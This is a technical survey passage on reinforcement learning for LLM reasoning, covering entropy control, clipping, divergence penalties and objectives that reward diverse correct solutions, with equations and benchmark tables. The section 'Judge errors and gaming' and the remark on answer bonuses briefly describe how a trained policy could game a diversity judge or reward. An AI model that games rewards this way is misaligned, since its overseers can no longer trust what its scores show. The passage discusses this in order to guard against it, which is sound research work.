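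Nobody has established which entropy schedule is best. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses clipping to make entropy rise and then fall, or oscillate as it declines. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that improved performance by minimising entropy, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance.

### The probability ratio and clip-higher

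Clipping works on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

to the objective, where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. A token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its ratio passes the upper limit. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token that started at 0.01 stops at about 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it.

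*DAPO*'s clip-higher raises only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. The difference compounds because the limits apply afresh to each batch. A token that earns a reward every time needs about 22 batches to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 with the limit at 0.2, and about 16 with it at 0.28.

Clipping can lower entropy even when no answer is better than another. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and every sampled token gets the same positive advantage. The policy samples the common token nine times as often, but each sample of the rare token changes the raw scores nine times as much, so the effects cancel on average. The upper clipping limit cuts off the large updates that favor rare tokens but keeps the small, frequent updates that favor common ones, which lowers entropy. With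 negative advantages, the lower limit stops the probabilities of rare tokens from falling further, which raises entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found both effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards and in a 3-billion-parameter model with real rewards.

In DAPO's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, adding clip-higher raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%. Nothing in the method stops entropy from rising too far. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics crashed with the limit of 0.28, so the limit was returned to 0.2. Clip-higher also has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is exactly 1 at that update.

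### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues restrain only the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For each token $i$ in a batch, they compute

$$C_i = \left(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\right)\left(A_i - \bar{A}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The value is high if a token is likely and rewarded, or unlikely and penalised, and both kinds of update sharpen the distribution. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

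**Clip-Cov** randomly selects tokens with high $C_i$ and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings, which remove 0.02% of tokens, chosen from those with $C_i$ between 1 and 5. **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest $C_i$ and penalises changes in their probabilities by adding $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to their part of the objective. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens with $\beta = 1$.

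KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points with Qwen2.5-32B across seven mathematics benchmarks, according to *Recipe* (2025), a page in the verl training library's documentation. Two thirds of the 6.4-point gain came from two AIME sets with 30 questions each.

Clip-Cov can also fail suddenly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the MATH-500 accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B run fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers had grown to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so nothing corrected the policy. In the long runs by Li, Wang and colleagues, Clip-Cov's entropy exploded after 300,000 samples, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 79.7% to 77.5%.

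Entropy was steadier in other runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, describes entropy drifting slowly from 0.73 to 0.64 under the original settings. It warns against confusing those settings with a later default that has a lower threshold and clips five times as many tokens.

### Giving wrong answers more weight

Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also trained the model only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. Except in the second row, each run made four updates per batch:

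| Method | Entropy | Maths, average accuracy | Maths, pass@64 | Code and instructions, pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
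| Advantages ≥ 0 only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Advantages ≤ 0 only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

Training on tokens with positive advantages gave the lowest entropy and training on those with negative advantages the highest, so Jin and colleagues conclude that positive-advantage tokens drive the fall in entropy. They therefore multiply the training loss on those tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2, and falls by the same amount when it is below. This gave the best average accuracy, though only 0.7 points above GRPO, and lowered pass@64 on code and instruction following.

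Most of the remedies raised pass@64 on mathematics by two to five points. These gains are smaller than they seem, since a single AIME question shifts the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. Making one update per batch did as well as most of the remedies, so it is worth trying before adding a new method, although it lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points.

W-Reinforce, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses a fixed weight $\lambda$ to emphasise wrong answers. Its objective is $\lambda J_{\text{pos}} - J_{\text{neg}}$, where $J_{\text{pos}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on wrong answers raises entropy. But when Li, Wang and colleagues ran W-Reinforce on Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 46.6% over three benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GRPO. Its pass@32 was also slightly lower.

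Simple arithmetic suggests why this weighting may not protect rare solutions. The two probabilities add up to one, so

$$\lambda J_{\text{pos}} - J_{\text{neg}} = (1+\lambda)\,J_{\text{pos}} - 1$$

With exact expected updates on whole answers, $\lambda$ therefore changes only the speed of training. For any value of $\lambda$, the policy passes through the same mixtures of correct answers as in the earlier three-answer example.

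Penalizing a wrong answer can even make a rare correct answer less likely. Suppose a common correct answer has probability 0.80, a rare correct one 0.10 and a wrong one 0.10. One step against the wrong answer, with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1, adds 0.80 to the common answer's raw score but only 0.10 to the rare one's. The rare answer's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.057.

The higher entropy in real runs must come from things this calculation leaves out, such as clipping, repeated updates and sampling noise. Training on wrong answers avoids one source of drift, because it never reinforces whichever correct answer happens to appear in a batch.

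### Entropy kept, strategies still lost

These comparisons measure entropy and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also used a judge model, checked against human labels, to group correct solutions by strategy. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods. It then compared their effective number of strategies with the base model's, calculating this number from the entropy of the strategies' shares.

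Every method narrowed the policy. Plain GRPO kept 94.2% of the effective number at 3 billion parameters and 89.6% at 7 billion. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov kept slightly more at both sizes, between 92.3% and 96.0%, although Clip-Cov's 93.5% at 7 billion was measured before that run failed. DAPO, which includes clip-higher, kept slightly less than GRPO at both sizes, at 91.1% and 88.8%. With one training seed, gaps of one to four points are too small to rank the methods, but the results give no sign that clip-higher's extra entropy preserves strategies.

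### Choosing a divergence

GRPO's usual KL penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. A forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 75% and 25%, and training cuts the second to 0.1%. The reverse KL is then 0.28, and it would rise only to 0.29 if the second solution's probability fell to zero. The forward KL is 1.17 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, which is why researchers call forward KL mass-covering.

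Forward KL also does more than reverse KL to restore an answer the policy has nearly lost. Its contribution to the gradient for logit $i$ is $\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}(i) - p_i)$, without the factor $p_i$ that weakens the reverse penalty. If a correct answer has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, as in the earlier example, this contribution is about 0.0001 at $\beta = 0.001$, compared with 0.000006 for reverse KL. But forward KL also pulls the policy back towards the reference model's wrong answers.

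DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, limits this problem by applying the penalty only where the base model is already reliable:

1. Sample eight answers to each training problem from the base model.
2. Put a problem in the "near-perfect" set if at least six answers are correct (seven for Qwen models), and store correct answers to it.
3. On that set, train the policy only to stay close to the base model, using the stored answers.
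4. On all other problems, use the ordinary clipped reward objective with no penalty.

With forward KL, step 3 amounts to supervised training on the base model's own correct answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested a Jensen–Shannon (JS) version. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, which matches the training data, and on Spider, which covers other subjects. "Greedy" means always taking the most likely token:

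| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The DPH-RL variants kept clearly more of the base model's pass@16 on Spider. On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL, and all the trained models in the table scored below the base model. In mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven benchmarks was 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with JS.

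DPH-RL changes both the penalty and which problems earn rewards, so the divergence may not explain all of the improvement. Raising the JS weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%, which suggests that the penalty itself matters there. On Spider, the smallest weight already gave 80.8%, compared with 76.7% for DAPO, so splitting the data probably explains part of the gain over DAPO.

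In theory, JS has no stronger pull on lost answers than reverse KL does. In the same example, its pull is weaker, at about 0.000002. Its results may come more from DPH-RL's use of stored answers from the base model, which keep appearing in training even after the policy stops producing them.

### When a fixed penalty fails

Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed reverse KL or JS penalty cannot always prevent concentration. Let $\nu$ be the division of probability among strategies, $R$ each strategy's average reward, and $\Delta_R$ the gap between the best and second-best strategies. The theorem concerns the division that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\nu[R] - \beta D$. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a threshold $C$ such that

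$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\beta} \geq C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_i \nu_i \geq 1-\epsilon$$

For reverse KL, the threshold follows from the formula for the regularised optimum given earlier. If the best strategy has a share $q$ under the reference model, it is enough that

$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\beta} \geq \log\frac{(1-q)(1-\epsilon)}{q\,\epsilon}$$

The right-hand side is about 5.7 for a strategy that starts at 25% and ends at 99%. A reward gap of only 0.0057 is then enough at $\beta = 0.001$, or 0.23 at $\beta = 0.04$, the two values of $\beta$ that DeepSeek used.

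If two strategies always produce correct answers and the verifier gives 0 or 1, the gap is zero and the condition never holds. It can hold if one strategy remains more reliable than the other, or if the reward includes a bonus for brevity or formatting. In the first case, concentrating on the more reliable strategy also raises accuracy on that problem, though it removes the alternative.

The theorem doesn't cover forward KL, which concentrates more slowly. In the earlier example of algebra and geometry, with success rates fixed at 90% and 80% and $\beta = 0.01$, the optimum gives the weaker strategy a probability of 0.005% under reverse KL, far less under JS, and 4.8% under forward KL. The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same penalty strength for each divergence, but the rate of concentration also differs. As the gap $\Delta_R$ grows, the weaker strategy's probability shrinks exponentially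 under reverse KL and JS, and roughly in proportion to $\beta/\Delta_R$ under forward KL.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 without a penalty, 43.3% with a KL penalty and 40.0% with a JS penalty. It cannot be confirmed from these runs that a reward gap caused the later drops in accuracy, because training can also narrow a policy when the objective's optimum is varied.

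Raising $\beta$ lets a penalty preserve diversity despite a larger reward gap, but it also holds back learning. In the database experiments, reverse KL no longer outperformed DAPO when its weight exceeded 0.02. At that weight, a reward gap of about 0.11 is enough to raise a strategy's probability from 25% to 99%.

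## Changing the objective to credit different correct solutions

Entropy bonuses, clipping and divergence penalties can slow the loss of diversity, but every correct rollout in a group still gets the same reward. Other methods change the objective to reward success over several attempts, give larger rewards to rare correct solutions, or set a target for how the policy should divide its probability among correct answers.

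### Rewarding success over several attempts

A policy that evaluators will judge by pass@k could train on pass@k directly. Differentiating $1-(1-p)^k$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary training gives each problem's gradient, $\nabla_\theta\, p$, a weight of 1. At $k = 8$, the weight is about 5.6 for a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so the harder problem's gradient gets about 90 times as much weight.

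A pass@k objective doesn't change the direction of the update on each problem. In the three-answer example, the policy therefore passes through the same mixtures of common and rare correct answers as in ordinary training, only at a different speed. The objective weights problems by difficulty and doesn't distinguish between correct strategies.

Training on pass@k can still protect variety indirectly. In the earlier example, strategy A solves half of the problems and B solves the other half. Suppose the policy can't tell which half a problem belongs to and uses B in 10% of rollouts. At $k = 8$, the problems that need B have a weight of 3.8, and those that need A have a weight below 0.000001, so training raises B's share until the two strategies are equally common. But if A and B solve the same problems, pass@k doesn't reward keeping both.

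Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, turned this objective into a training method. In the simplest version, they split the rollouts for a problem into sets of $k$, give a set a reward of 1 if any rollout in it is correct, and assign the set's advantage to every rollout in it. This needs many rollouts, so they also tried drawing overlapping sets at random from the same rollouts. With 32 rollouts, this did about as well as separate sets did with 128.

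Averaging over every possible set removes the randomness altogether. If $N_-$ of the $N$ rollouts are wrong, the average set reward and the advantage of a correct rollout are

$$\bar{R} = 1 - \binom{N_-}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad A_+ = \frac{1-\bar{R}}{\sqrt{\bar{R}(1-\bar{R})}}$$

For groups of eight and $k = 4$, this gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout, GRPO | Advantage of a correct rollout, pass@4 training |
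| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | no signal |

When five of eight rollouts are correct, only three are wrong, so every set of four contains a success and training on that problem stops. This may also help the method protect variety, because strategies missing from the rollouts are most at risk on problems the policy already solves well.

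### Is pass@k a good objective?

Pass@k is a useful diagnostic, but there is a good case against training on it. With k = 8, one success and seven failures score as well as eight successes, so the incentive to become reliable weakens while the policy still fails often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SetPO* that gains in pass@k may bring little improvement in pass@1, or even reduce it.

Lochab and colleagues found such a reduction when they compared training methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@k training scored 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than GRPO on pass@1 and only 0.2 to 3.1 points higher on pass@64. Similarly, Qu and colleagues found that pass@k training lowered both measures on very hard problems.

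In reply, Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k training raised pass@k without harming pass@1 in their runs. They also propose using it as a phase before returning to the ordinary objective. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of logic puzzles. I think this supports using pass@k training as a temporary phase more than as a permanent objective, because it can find solutions to hard problems that ordinary training can then make reliable.

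### MaxRL

*MaxRL* keeps the emphasis on hard problems without dropping the others. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that supervised learning maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the probability itself. The two are related by the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

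Since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the $k=1$ term. MaxRL keeps the first $N$ terms, where $N$ is the number of rollouts, and weights each problem by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$.

The change to the code is small. A basic policy gradient sums $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct rollouts and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts, $K$, and makes no update if there are none. When at least one rollout is correct, the average over correct rollouts has expectation $\nabla_\theta \log p$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is the product of the two, which gives exactly the weight above. *RL2ML* (2026) extends MaxRL to a wider family of objectives and preserves this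 exact match between the objective and what a finite group can estimate.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | pass@8 | MaxRL, 8 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | almost 0 | 1.05 |

GRPO gives a problem the model solves 95% of the time as much weight as one it solves 5% of the time. The MaxRL team suspects that this extra weight on easy problems contributes to the drop in pass@k.

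The mathematics experiments with MaxRL used the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, trained on about 50,000 problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It raised pass@k above both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same result. In a maze task with a much smaller model, MaxRL did better with 16 rollouts per prompt than GRPO did with 128.

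These are gains in how many problems the model can solve. MaxRL still gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so a common strategy receives more total credit than a rare one. Correct-mode diversity fell under MaxRL in at least four of the five ModeBench domains, so d'Aliberti and colleagues' addition of replay, covered in the next section, matters.

### Bonuses for rare final answers

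A simple way to reward rarity is to count final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples, so keeping counts is practical. They add a bonus for answer $a$ to question $x$,

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has sampled that answer. During the update, they exclude the final-answer tokens from the loss. Otherwise, the policy could collect the bonus by changing the number at the end of the same reasoning.

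With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, this bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers were the reason. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains credit for its first three appearances and loses credit after the fourth.

They also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the current group. This raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 under GRPO to 5.4 on unsolved questions, but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. The historical bonus was better at finding solutions during training, while the within-group penalty kept pass@k higher at the end.

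Neither bonus rewards different correct strategies, because when a question has one right answer, they can only add variety among wrong answers. The within-group penalty also penalizes agreement on the right answer. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each matches six others and receives a penalty of 6/8 times the bonus coefficient, while the wrong rollout receives none. These bonuses are suited to finding a first correct answer and become less useful once the policy succeeds regularly.

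The same experiments suggest that narrowing spreads from some problems to others. On questions the policy had not yet solved during training, it gave fewer distinct answers than the base model did with the same number of samples. Those questions had produced no reward signal, so the loss of variety seems to have come from updates on other questions. But the answers were all wrong, so this doesn't show that correct strategies disappear in the same way.

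### Sharing credit among strategies

Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues' method in *Rewarding the Rare*, gives extra credit to rare strategies instead of rare answers. A judge model clusters the rollouts for each problem by strategy. The method then divides each rollout's GRPO advantage by $f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the number of rollouts in its cluster and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

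Suppose six rollouts are correct, five using strategy A and one using B. GRPO gives A five times as much total credit as B. At $\alpha = 1$, each A rollout keeps a fifth of its advantage, so A and B get equal total credit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each A rollout keeps $1/\sqrt{5}$ of its advantage, so A gets $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as much as B.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, reaches the same balance through the reward. It divides each rollout's reward by the share of the group with the same outcome, then computes GRPO advantages as usual. With exact expected updates, the change in each logit becomes

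$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The factor $p_i$ no longer multiplies the reward. In the three-answer example, the common correct answer (probability 0.30) now gets an update of +0.40 and the rare one (0.10) gets +0.80, compared with +0.18 and +0.06 under ordinary training. The updates stop when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so here the two correct answers split the probability evenly.

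The two methods treat a group differently even though both equalise the positive credit before any baseline. Add two wrong rollouts to the six correct ones, each with a strategy of its own:

| | Each A rollout | A in total | B | Each wrong rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +0.58 | +2.89 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Uniqueness-aware, $\alpha = 1$ | +0.12 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.17 | −0.85 | +2.54 | −0.85 |

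Inverse probability scaling gives the five correct A rollouts a negative advantage because A already has more than half of the probability. Uniqueness-aware weighting never penalises a correct rollout, but it applies the full penalty to a failed attempt at a rare strategy and only a fraction of it to a failed attempt at a common one. This could make the policy less likely to sample new strategies.

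Inverse probability scaling also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the final answer and only one answer is correct, all correct rollouts get the same scaled reward. GRPO's normalisation then cancels the scaling, leaving ordinary GRPO. To preserve different solutions that reach the same answer, the method needs a rule for sorting them into modes.

SetPO, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses embedding distances instead of clusters. It scores a group's diversity as the average of $-\log(1+m_j)$, where $m_j$ is rollout $j$'s average similarity to the others. A rollout's credit $s_i$ is how much this score drops when the rollout is removed, and its new advantage is $A_i + \lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the credit. If a group has five identical A rollouts and one B rollout completely unlike them, B's credit is +0.20 and each A rollout's is −0.04.

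SetPO adds its diversity term instead of multiplying by it, so the term still has an effect when all six rollouts are correct and GRPO's advantages are zero. When all six are wrong, it rewards the most unusual wrong rollout.

### What the rarity methods achieved

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,523 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. They report the average height of the pass@k curve up to a given $k$. On AIME, the average up to $k = 64$ was 0.160 for their method, 0.116 for ordinary GRPO and 0.131 for the untrained model. The gains in physics and medicine were under 0.01. On the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method's lead over the untrained model had disappeared by $k = 256$.

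They also checked strategies directly by collecting human-written solutions to 20 AIME problems, merging those with the same main idea, and counting how many of these ideas appeared among the correct answers in 32 samples. The trained model covered more ideas than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known ideas, while the untrained model found two. This is encouraging, but they didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO in the comparison, so the test doesn't show how much the extra credit for rarity contributed.

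SetPO raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. On Countdown, with seven rollouts per prompt, the number of problems for which the model gave at least two distinct correct solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions to those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. SetPO also solved more problems than GRPO, which may explain part of these increases, because the counts, unlike PCMD, don't separate variety from accuracy.

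Sinha and colleagues found that inverse probability scaling cut the distance from the ideal distribution by about 90% compared with GRPO on the small grid with four equally good regions. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, it cut the distance by only 29%.

### Setting a target distribution

Lochab and colleagues write into the objective how probability should be divided among answers. Their uniform-correct policy gives no probability to wrong answers and equal probability to all correct ones. One argument for this policy is that it is robust if a few correct answers become unusable and nobody knows in advance which. In the worst case, an even split keeps the most probability on the correct answers that remain usable.

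Uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO) maximises

$$\log Z - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of a correct answer, $q$ is the policy's distribution among correct answers, $u$ is the uniform one and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the $n$ correct rollouts and divides it according to the weights

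$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j 1/\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}$$

A correct rollout therefore gets more credit if it is less likely under the policy. In the group with five A rollouts and one B, suppose each A rollout is five times as likely as the B rollout. At $\tau = 1$, the five A rollouts together get +1.73 and the B rollout gets +1.73. The total credit for correct rollouts is the same as under GRPO.

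The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | 1.5B, pass@1 / pass@64 | DeepSeek-Distill 7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 / pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Pass@k training | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% / 74.0% | 48.8% / 81.7% | 31.6% / 70.3% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

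UCPO had the best pass@64 on all three models, with almost no loss in pass@1 on the two larger ones. The headline gain of ten points on AIME 2024 amounts to three questions. Equation diversity among correct answers was 0.182 under GRPO, 0.215 under UCPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus.

UCPO needs no judge, but the likelihood of a text is a poor measure of how rare its strategy is. If strategy A has a thousand possible wordings and strategy B has ten, a policy that is uniform over correct texts uses A 99% of the time. Likelihood also falls with length. Adding 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each makes a rollout about 38,000 times less likely, so without an adjustment for length, the longest correct rollout would get nearly all of the redistributed credit.

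*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, a related method based on distribution matching. For each group of rollouts, DMPO builds a target distribution in which rollout $i$ has probability proportional to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. It adds a term to the GRPO loss that penalizes the mean squared difference between this target and the policy's own distribution over the group. To avoid favouring short answers, it computes the policy's distribution from the average log-probability per token.

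Averaging log-probability over tokens greatly shrinks the measured difference between strategies. If the policy chooses A three times as often as B, their total log-probabilities differ by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Over a 1,000-token answer, that is about 0.001 per token, so A and B appear almost equally likely and the added term does little to balance them.

DMPO improved results on hard optimisation tasks such as route planning, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. Its average solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it gained about two points on mathematics and unrelated tasks. These scores measure answer quality, so they are not direct evidence that the policy kept more strategies.

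### Prompting for another method

Reweighting can only credit strategies that appear in the group. Mesh Learning and ROAM-GRPO add some that don't.

In Mesh Learning, by Huang and colleagues, a separate coach model writes several short strategy descriptions for each problem before training starts. A description names a method but contains no calculations or answer. Each description starts its own group of rollouts, in which the policy first considers whether the method applies. The training loss excludes the coach's text and adds a term that balances progress across strategies. At test time, the policy proposes and checks a strategy without the coach.

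This avoids sorting rollouts afterwards, but the label is accurate only if the policy follows the suggested method. Huang and colleagues report gains over strong baselines of up to 13.4 points with Qwen models and 11.5 with Phi models on mathematics, science and code tests. Some of the improvement may come from the habit of checking a plan before starting. They also prove that, under certain conditions, every strategy keeps a nonzero probability, though it could be negligible.

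ROAM-GRPO looks for alternatives only after the policy has solved a problem reliably. Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, use this procedure:

1. When enough of the eight rollouts for a problem are correct, take the problem out of GRPO training for that step.
2. Show the policy one of its own solutions as "Method 1" and ask for a genuinely different "Method 2".
3. Keep alternatives that reach the right answer, that a judge model finds logically sound, and that it rates below 95 out of 100 for similarity to the original.
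4. Fine-tune the policy on the most different alternative and on its shortest ordinary solution, using the original prompt.

They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 hard mathematics problems. Another judge later counted the different methods among correct answers to problems that both models could solve. ROAM-GRPO used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO on MATH. A version of ROAM-GRPO that began with 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO used 0.10 more on the harder Omni-MATH benchmark. The MATH result probably understates the effect, since ROAM-GRPO had fewer correct answers in which a second method could appear.

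Pass@1 on MATH was much lower than with GRPO, at 55.5% against 69.7% at step 6,000. ROAM-GRPO's best pass@16 on MATH was also slightly lower (89.8% against 91.0%). On Omni-MATH, the delayed version reached 46.0%, against a best of 41.3% for GRPO, but its score fluctuated afterwards, and picking the best checkpoint on the test set overstates how well an unstable method performs. So far, the results support the claim that a model can learn an alternative it had stopped using more strongly than they support using ROAM-GRPO for training.

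### Judge errors and gaming

A judge's mistakes directly affect the reward. Suppose it splits the five A rollouts into clusters of three and two because of their wording. At $\alpha = 1$, A then gets twice as much total credit as B. If the judge instead puts one A rollout in a cluster of its own, that rollout earns four times as much credit as each of the other four, and the policy learns to write like it. If it merges B with A, each of the six rollouts gets one sixth of its advantage, and B no longer gets extra credit for being rare.

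The judge's random mistakes partly average out over many groups. A consistent mistake is worse, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly labels as new. The verifier doesn't prevent this, since it checks only the final answer. For example, a policy could name an unusual method in its solution, solve the problem in the usual way and still receive the extra credit.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains models on open-ended prompts where no verifier exists, shows how many safeguards a diversity reward can need. A response earns the reward only if it passes a quality threshold set from the untrained model's responses to the same prompt, and separate penalties apply to excess length, language switching and formatting tricks. In RLVR, the equivalent precautions are to reward novelty only in correct rollouts, check a sample of the rewarded reasoning by hand, and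 measure the final result with a judge not used in training.

### When a rare method is rare for a reason

Some methods are rare because they usually fail. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts use A and 11 of them are correct, while four use B and only one is correct. Adding up the advantages for each strategy gives:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Uniqueness-aware, $\alpha = 1$ | +0.4 | −1.2 |
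| Inverse probability scaling by correct mode | −2.2 | +2.2 |

Uniqueness-aware weighting still favours A because it gives B's failures as much extra weight as its success. Inverse probability scaling instead favours B because it treats "correct by A" and "correct by B" as outcomes that should be equally likely, however often each method fails.

Partial credit makes this worse because inverse probability scaling, with exact updates, makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If the only correct answer earns 1.1 and each of 100 possible wrong answers earns 0.1 for good formatting, the policy settles at about 10% accuracy.

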